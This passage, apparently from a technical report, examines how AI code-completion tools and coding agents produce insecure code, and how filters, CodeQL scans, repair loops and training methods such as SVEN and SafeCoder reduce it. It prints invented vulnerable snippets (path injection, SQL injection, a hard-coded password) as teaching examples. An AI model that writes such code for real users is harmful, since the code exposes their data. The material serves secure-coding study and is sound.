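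Copilot has roughly 200 milliseconds for a completion. The first tier would use up to about a third of that time, and the second alone would exceed it. A completion tool could drop suspicious suggestions instead of running the second tier, but it would then lose that tier's corrections. An agent that works for several minutes has time for both.

### How accurate the rules are

Meta's accuracy figures come from the CyberSecEval benchmark, which measures how often language models write insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues first ran the detector on open-source projects to find insecure lines. For each completion test, they gave a model the ten lines before an insecure line and asked it to continue. For each instruction test, they had a language model turn the code around the insecure line into a written request.

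They then labelled 50 responses in each language by hand as secure or insecure. On these 400 or so responses, the detector had 96% precision and 79% recall.

The detector's recall is probably lower on ordinary code. Every test started from a place in code where one of the detector's own rules had matched, so the models' mistakes were disproportionately likely to be kinds the rules cover, and other kinds could enter the sample only by chance.

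The detector's precision would also fall in normal use. On average, it flagged code from the models in the study in 30% of the tests. If it flagged the same share of the labelled responses, its false-positive rate was about 1.9%. At the 2% fault rate used earlier for DeepDevVuln, the detector's precision would then be about 46%. This is still more than twice DeepDevVuln's 21%, though the two detectors were evaluated on different tests.

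The only independent accuracy figures for CodeShield appear to come from a competitor. *STELP* (2026), which presents a tool for safely running model-written programs, reports that CodeShield blocked 68% of malicious samples and allowed 93% of harmless ones, while STELP blocked all the malicious samples and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. Deliberately malicious code differs from careless code, and the comparison favours a tool that permits only an approved subset of the language. Still, with a 7% false-positive rate, only about 17% of the samples CodeShield blocked would be faulty if 2% of all samples were.

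*LLM-CSEC* (2025) uses CodeShield, CodeQL and the commercial analyser Snyk Code to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs written by language models.

What a scanner catches depends largely on its rules. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested the free edition of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. Semgrep reported 19 other issues but none of the four known ones. A language model found three of them, though not on every attempt. Semgrep ran with publicly available rule sets and might have done better with custom ones. CodeShield has its own rules, so its result could differ, but it also cannot recognise a weakness that no rule describes.

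Measuring CodeShield's benefit on CyberSecEval would be circular, like testing DeepDevVuln against CodeQL, because both use the same detector. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code in 30.55% of completion tests, and Meta recommended CodeShield as a remedy. If CodeShield removed everything the detector flagged, that rate would fall close to zero, even if the code still had faults that the detector missed.

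### What GitHub runs on its agent's code

CodeShield can block code or add a warning, but according to *STELP* it does not send its findings back to the model for another attempt. GitHub's checks on its cloud agent do. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) introduced them in October 2025. After the agent writes new code, it runs four tools:

- CodeQL looks for insecure code.
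- Secret scanning looks for passwords, keys and tokens.
- A dependency check looks up any newly added software packages in the GitHub Advisory Database, a public list of known problems. It reports malware and vulnerabilities with a severity of High or Critical.
- Copilot code review, which uses a language model, looks for quality problems. Since September 2026 it has also been able to build the program and run tests, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).

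Copilot's published filters for completions include no equivalent of the dependency check. A single suggested line can add a package with a known vulnerability and still look normal.

If a tool finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before completing the pull request. GitHub does not promise that the fix will work, and its documentation does not describe any finding that would stop the agent from submitting its work. But the agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, so a person has to do that. If the project requires approvals, the person who gave the agent the task cannot provide one. The reviewer can check the session log to see what the tools found and what the agent did about it.

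The validation tools for GitHub's Copilot coding agent are free and on by default. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn each one off separately. GitHub suggests they might do this because CodeQL runs slowly (*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026) or because a tool conflicts with other security products. In April, GitHub started running the tools in parallel, which it says made them 20% faster (*Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster*, 2026).

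In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI Codex. *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (GitHub, 2026), which announced the change, also gives the only published result, that the checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. That is few for about eight months on a service of GitHub's size. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, reports that GitHub detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities across its products between January and October 2026. GitHub does not say how many changes the tools scanned. The agent may write few faults that these tools can find, or GitHub may have counted only the clearest cases.

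CodeQL also does not support every language. For example, it would miss a PHP search page that pastes the visitor's words into a database command, although CodeShield has rules for PHP. GitHub introduced a separate tool that uses AI to examine pull requests in PHP, shell scripts and other languages CodeQL does not cover. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the tool's findings are advisory and cannot block a merge. In late October, GitHub released a preview of a version that scans whole repositories. This version can also find issues that rules miss in languages CodeQL supports, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026).

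### A flaw across two files

A check on a finished change can follow data from one file to another. In this invented example, a web shop keeps its sales reports in a folder. The file `storage.py` contains a function that opens a report:

```
REPORTS = "/srv/shop/reports/"

def read_report(name):
    return open(REPORTS + name).read()
```

Another file, `routes.py`, lets visitors request a report by name:

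```
@app.get("/report")
def report():
    return read_report(request.args["name"])
```

If a visitor asks for `../settings.py`, the program opens `/srv/shop/reports/../settings.py`. The two dots mean "the folder above", so the visitor receives the shop's settings file, which may contain the database password. This attack is called path injection, and it is one of the named targets of Copilot's filter.

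Neither file is clearly wrong by itself. Programs routinely open files whose names are in variables, and `read_report` would be safe if only trusted code called it. The second file passes a visitor's input to a function, as almost every web application does. A rule that flagged either pattern alone would produce many false alarms.

CodeQL can connect the two in four steps:

1. It marks `request.args["name"]` as a source, because a visitor controls it.
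2. It finds that `report` passes this value to `read_report`, where it becomes `name`.
3. It follows `name` into the longer string `REPORTS + name`.
4. It finds that this string reaches `open`, a dangerous destination for a visitor's input, without any check on the way.

This also works if `storage.py` is years old and the agent wrote only `routes.py`, as long as CodeQL analyses both files. A filter that reads only the new suggestion cannot determine what `read_report` does.

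Analysing the whole program can also prevent false alarms. If `routes.py` first compared the name with a list of permitted reports, or if every caller used a fixed name, an analyser that recognised this would not raise an alert. Missing context of this kind was a common problem in the trial by Steenhoek and colleagues. But CodeQL can miss most of the faults even in complete programs.

### The cost of checking later

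By the time a scan runs on a finished change, the agent may have written other code that depends on the flawed code. If five more functions now call `read_report`, changing it to reject some names could break any of them, whereas a filter at the cursor would have had only one line to replace.

The agent's scans do not cover code that a developer writes with inline completions. After Copilot's own filters, the first check on that code may be a local security review that the developer chooses to run, or a scan of the pull request. A pull request scan also covers code the developer typed or pasted and any changes reviewers made. But someone has to act on its results, and reviewers already have a lot to read. Pogorelec cites a survey of 200 security and technology leaders in which 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their biggest software security challenge.

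Some faults appear only when the program handles real traffic or interacts with other services, after all of these scans have run.

### When a model repairs its own code

GitHub has not published how often its agent's repairs succeed, or how often they break the program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for three open models writing Python. The methods it tested differed mainly in when the model received an analyser's alerts.

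In one method, called Steering, Semgrep ran after each new line that left the code in a valid state. When it raised an alert, Steering deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. If the same alert came back, the model started again from the beginning, because a model that has imported a package tends to keep using it. In a second method, FDSP, the model finished the program first, received a report from the analyser Bandit, and tried several repairs. In a third, Self-Refine, the model criticised and revised its own work without an analyser.

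The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, on 73 tasks. The last column compares how much text the model generated.

| Method | Program works | Judged secure | Works and secure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

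All three methods increased the number of programs that both worked and were secure, but they also broke some that had worked. With early feedback, the model generated much less output than with a report at the end, and the final code was about equally good. Early feedback was still far too slow for completions, because restarting the model and running Semgrep after each line raised the average time per program from 2 seconds to about 19. Lunghi and colleagues ruled out CodeQL because it is even slower.

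Self-Refine did nearly as well as the others, so much of the improvement may come from giving the model another attempt. The benchmark also favoured the analysers, because it included only tasks where Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. A language model judged whether the results were secure. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33, so "secure" is a fairly loose standard here.

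No method significantly improved the two weaker models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. With Steering, the larger one's share of working programs fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The models differed most clearly on alerts about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Replacing it usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek produced a working and secure program in 21 of the 33 cases where this alert interrupted it, and broke none. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23. Alerts that required only swapping the standard XML parser for a safer one caused much less damage.

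Models also followed alerts that were wrong for the task. In a second benchmark, each program was a web server that had to accept connections from other machines. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this, which is sensible in many other situations. The prompt told the models to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task, but in 79 of 83 cases they removed the setting, so the server accepted connections only from its own machine. For DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%. It also reduced the share that test attacks could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the attacks could not reach some of the servers.

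Copilot's agent has some protection against such repairs because it runs the project's tests. Those tests would catch a broken calculation, but a server that accepts only local connections can pass tests run on the same machine and then fail once the company deploys it. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them.

A repair loop also cannot fix flaws that its analyser misses. On a third benchmark, 62% of DeepSeek's working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% of the failing programs. Fixing every flagged program would have reduced the insecure share to about 59%.

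The choice of measure changed the conclusion too. On the 73 tasks that favoured the analysers, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between analyser-guided methods and no feedback. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share that worked and that the separate judge considered secure rose significantly in only two. They did not test CodeQL or full coding agents, so GitHub's loop may do better, but counting the alerts its agent has cleared would not show whether it does.

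## Training completion models to write safer code

A filter can act only on what a model has already written. The alternative is model-level alignment, which here means training the model to write safer code. Researchers showed in 2023 that this works on small models. GitHub, Cursor and JetBrains have since described how they train their completion models, and none lists security as a goal.

### SVEN and SafeCoder

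*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) presented SVEN, a method that trains a short series of vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The model processes these vectors before it reads the developer's code, and they add only about 0.1% to its parameters. He and Vechev trained one set to steer the model towards secure code and another to steer it towards vulnerable code. A vendor would attach only the secure-code set.

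The training data consisted of 803 pairs of C, C++ and Python functions from before and after a security fix on GitHub, covering nine CWE types. In one pair, the fix adds a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which neutralises any script hidden in a visitor's text. He and Vechev checked the pairs by hand, because many commits that look like security fixes also change other things. Training on 19 times as many unchecked pairs instead made both security and correctness worse.

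Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_LM + w_CT L_CT + w_KL L_KL

The first term, L_LM, falls when the secure vectors make the repaired code more likely. The second, L_CT, falls when the secure vectors make that code more likely than the vulnerable vectors do. Both terms cover only the code that the fix changed. The third, L_KL, covers the rest of the function and rises when the model's predictions move away from the original ones. The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between security and ordinary ability.

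*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, a training method for models that follow instructions. The researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for likely security fixes and kept those where a CodeQL alert disappeared after the change. This produced 465 more pairs of insecure and fixed code, for a total of 1,268 covering 25 CWE types in six languages. One pair lengthens an RSA key from 1,024 bits to 2,048, correcting a mistake Chen and colleagues had seen in Codex. SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction examples and trains the model to make the secure tokens more likely and the insecure ones less likely.

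The table gives results for one model from each paper. The last column is the share of short Python problems solved in a single attempt. The two papers used different security tests, so their secure-code rates are not directly comparable.

| Model and training | Secure code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, original | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 92.3% | 11.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B, original | 57.0% | 28.6% |
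| CodeLlama-7B, ordinary instruction tuning | 66.6% | 36.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B, instruction tuning with SafeCoder | 91.2% | 35.9% |

With SVEN, CodeGen solved about a sixth fewer problems at the first attempt. The loss almost disappeared when the model had 100 attempts at each problem, but a developer usually sees one suggestion. SafeCoder caused a much smaller loss. Ordinary instruction tuning improved security by only about ten points, so training a model to be helpful does not replace training it to write secure code.

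SVEN's completions also stayed secure when the surrounding code was flawed. He and Vechev repeated a test by Pearce and colleagues that made small changes around one database task, including to the neighbouring code. The original model's security rate varied with these changes, but with SVEN it was 100% every time. SVEN would be expected to do best on this weakness, because SQL injection made up a quarter of its training data.

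The two methods gave different results on weaknesses outside their training data. He and Vechev found that SVEN raised the share of secure code from 53.4% to 77.1% on four such CWE types, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 others. With SafeCoder, the share rose by about ten percentage points for one of four models, fell by four for another and barely changed for the other two. He and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder did not generalise well to new types of weakness. They also noted that it did not handle pretrained completion models, so SVEN is the closer precedent for a tool like Copilot.

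### Results from 2025 and 2026

Both early papers measured security and correctness on separate tasks, so a model could have written safe code that did not work. Newer papers often count only code that is both secure and correct. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports an average improvement of 11.9% on that measure over methods such as SVEN across five code models. Its method trains on signals from several of a model's upper layers instead of only the last.

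*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after extra training. Developers can add this difference to the model's weights to change its behaviour. Across six code models, the share of completions that were secure and worked rose by between 2.1 and 36.0 percentage points, and by up to 39.1 points for weaknesses outside the training data. Because the gains varied so widely, a vendor would have to try the method to know how much its own model would improve.

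*SecPI* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to consider security without being told to. It needed only about 1,300 examples, while an earlier method used reinforcement learning on 78,000. Simply telling a model to write secure code lowered scores on a programming benchmark by 4.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. However, such reasoning takes too long for inline completion.

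Some reported gains carry over only weakly to other tests. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on code that a judging model had passed as secure. The share of secure completions rose from 58.9% to 76.3% on one set of tasks, but the same judging model scored the results, and the researchers had generated the tasks in the same way as the training examples. On the separate CyberSecEval benchmark, the share rose only from 23.4% to 26.3%.

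Training on ordinary code without a security check lowered the share of secure code on the first set of tasks to 49.6%, though the model solved more programming problems. On CyberSecEval, the same training raised the secure share to 29.1%, more than training on secure code did. Which training data looks safer therefore depends on the test.

### What vendors reward

The accounts from GitHub, Cursor and JetBrains describe a great deal of training beyond predicting text.

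Before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, GitHub trained Copilot's completion model further on nearly 10 million repositories. The company compares new models partly by how many suggested characters developers accept and keep. An early version wrote too many comments because the reward favoured long completions, so GitHub added a penalty.

Copilot's model for predicting the next edit learned from recorded editing sessions. GitHub then had a large reasoning model grade its suggestions, and GitHub regularly updates the grading criteria after reviewing the results.

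Cursor, a code editor built around AI, trains its Tab model on users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If developers accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. Cursor considered a separate filter for unwanted suggestions but instead trained the model not to produce them. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them 28% more often.

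JetBrains trained its Mellum models from scratch. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a final training stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse completions, as judged by another language model. This stage was meant to make the code more readable and stop the model from filling empty functions with placeholders.

| Model | What the final training stage rewards |
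|---|---|
| Copilot completions | Valid code in the project's style, relevance, less manual work, modern libraries |
| Copilot next edit suggestions | Correct edits that are easy to read |
| Cursor Tab | Suggestions that developers accept |
| JetBrains Mellum | Readable and useful code |

These models are therefore no longer "lightly tuned" in general, but they may still be lightly tuned for security. The companies may do more than they publish, and some of their training goals could improve security by accident. Training a model to prefer modern libraries, for example, steers it away from old functions with unsafe defaults. JetBrains also removed personal data from Mellum's training set and used only permissively licensed code, which should leave less for public-code and identifier filters to catch.

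Training for other goals could make security worse. Suppose developers accept a database query built from strings 40% of the time, because it matches the rest of the file, and a safer version 35% of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the unsafe query would get an average reward of 0.15 and the safer one 0.10. Developers could prevent this by reliably rejecting insecure code, but few seem to check. The survey in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 81.1% of participants had noticed security problems in next-edit suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly verified that suggested code was secure.

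### Whether models still copy flaws

Current models still copy flaws from surrounding code, and the clearest evidence comes from coding agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tested five agents on 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each task, the researchers removed the code at the site of a known memory fault and asked the agent to replace it. They prepared two versions of each project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was safe in one and unsafe in the other. Each agent tried every version five times. An attempt succeeded if the program compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the fault.

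On average, the success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. The largest gap was for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 91% of attempts with safe code nearby and 42% with unsafe code. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also tended to succeed less often with unsafe code nearby. The researchers chose places where a serious mistake was possible and changed the similar code to be mostly safe or mostly unsafe, so the gap in everyday work is probably smaller. In a second test, where three agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones, the gap averaged 7.8 points.

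Instructions to the agents changed the gap but did not close it. Asking them to follow the project's style widened it to between 39 and 55 points in the C and C++ tasks. This is a concern for completion models because GitHub rewards its own models for matching the project's style. Warnings about copied bugs and general reminders about security left gaps of 11 to 32 points.

Filtering would have left most of this difference in place. If every failed attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol were a vulnerability, a filter with DeepDevVuln's error rates would leave about 4% of the displayed code faulty in the safe projects and 35% in the unsafe ones.

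When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents found the fault 69.9% of the time on average. Having a model review its own code might therefore work as a filter. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the result does not show how often such a review would raise false alarms.

Two other studies are closer to code completion. In one of them, *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 faulty pieces of Python code, turned them into comments and placed them near a gap that Copilot or Cursor had to fill. Commented-out code does not run, but both tools imitated it, and the rate of defective output reached 58.17%. They also completed a faulty pattern after the researchers deleted half of it. Telling the tools to ignore the comments reduced the defects by no more than 21.84%. Only 207 of the 1,000 faults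 were security vulnerabilities, and the tools were running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

Lyu and colleagues examined next-edit suggestions, which draw on recently viewed files and on past edits, including ones the developer has undone. In certain scenarios, more than 70% of suggestions contained exploitable patterns. In one case they describe, a developer briefly opened a settings file, and the tool later suggested the file's secret key elsewhere in the code. The developer had excluded the file from the tool's index, but its contents still reached the model through the record of recently viewed files. Training a model not to memorise keys would not prevent this, because the key was in the prompt.

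### One file with three flaws

This invented file belongs to a web shop. It builds a database query from strings, contains a password and does not check who is asking:

```
@app.get("/orders")
def list_orders():
    db = psycopg2.connect(dbname="shop", user="app", password="tulip-harbour-42")
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + request.args["customer"] + "'")
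    return jsonify(cur.fetchall())

@app.post("/orders/delete")
def delete_order():
```

The developer has just typed the last two lines. A model that imitates the function above might continue:

```
    db = psycopg2.connect(dbname="shop", user="app", password="tulip-harbour-42")
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = " + request.form["id"])
    db.commit()
    return "", 204
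```

Anyone who can reach this page can delete an order without logging in. A visitor who sends `0 OR TRUE` as the order number deletes every order. The table shows what each check could do about the suggestion.

| Check | Query built from strings | Password | No login check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-code filter | Passes it unless the text is public | Passes it unless the text is public | Passes it |
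| Offensive-content filter | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Copilot's rule on identifiers | Passes it | Could cut the text here | Passes it |
| Copilot's vulnerability filter | Could catch it | Could catch it | Probably passes it |
| Secret scanning of the finished change | Passes it | Could catch it | Passes it |
| CodeQL on the finished change | Should catch it | Could catch it | Probably passes it |

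The missing login check is the hardest to catch because there is no suspicious text to match. A rule could flag every page that deletes data without a login check, but it would raise false alarms in projects that check logins centrally. Whoever writes the rule would also need to know which pages the shop means to leave open.

Catching a flawed suggestion does not produce a good one, because Copilot's next attempt still starts from `list_orders`, the flawed function already in the file. The filters apply only to suggestions, so they leave that function unchanged.

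A model with better training might write this instead:

```
    if not current_user.is_authenticated:
        abort(401)
    db = psycopg2.connect(dbname="shop", user="app", password=os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"])
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer = %s",
                (request.form["id"], current_user.id))
    db.commit()
    return "", 204
```

This version requires a login, reads the password from an environment variable and sends the values separately from the command. It also lets customers delete only their own orders. But it works only if the project has a login system that provides `current_user`, stores the same customer identifier in its database and sets `DB_PASSWORD`. Otherwise the safer code fails where the unsafe code would have run. Training that rewards passing tests or matching the file could therefore favour the unsafe version.

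Models already differ in how well they avoid these three flaws. Mou and colleagues tested 20 models, most from 2023 and 2024, on 18 completion tasks for each flaw. The models avoided SQL injection in 89% to 100% of cases, hard-coded credentials in 50% to 89%, and missing authentication in 56% to 94%. SQL injection is the easiest of the three to fix within a single line, while fixes for the other two often depend on how the rest of the project works.

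### Training or filtering

Training can teach a model to write safe code, including code that avoids some weaknesses that weren't in the training data. It happens before the model is used, so the time limit on filters doesn't apply to it. Training can also be quick. SVEN took less than three hours to train, even for models with more than 6 billion parameters.

However, the gains may not last. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that each new model family needs its own fine-tuning run. Retraining all of a model's weights on a narrow set of examples can also make the model forget other things it had learned. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) changed only selected weights. It still found a trade-off between security and correctness, and needed a second round of training to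 recover working code.

Other training can also dilute the effect. When Mou and colleagues combined secure code with general code in training, 53.7% of the output on their original tasks was secure, compared with 63.0% when they used secure code alone. Cursor collects new data and updates its model every 1.5 to 2 hours, so it would have to keep checking that a security gain had lasted.

Filters are still easier to inspect and correct, at least when they use rules rather than a neural network. But they have theoretical limits. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are harmful prompts for some models that no filter can distinguish from harmless ones if it has much less computing power than the model. This result applies more to deliberate attacks than to a developer's careless code.

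The two approaches also work together, as He and Vechev noted when they compared SVEN with GitHub's filter. The next table combines their results for CodeGen-2.7B with DeepDevVuln's error rates.

| Faulty share of displayed code | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41% | 21% |
| Model with SVEN | 8% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of faults in both rows. It might catch a smaller share after training, because both methods learn from known types of weakness and the faults that remain may be the unusual ones. Chan and colleagues did get their best filtered results on a tuned model, but that model wasn't tuned for security.

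SVEN partly avoids the choice. Its vectors are separate from the model, so a vendor could attach, test and remove them much as it does with a filter. The vendor would still need a new set for each new model.
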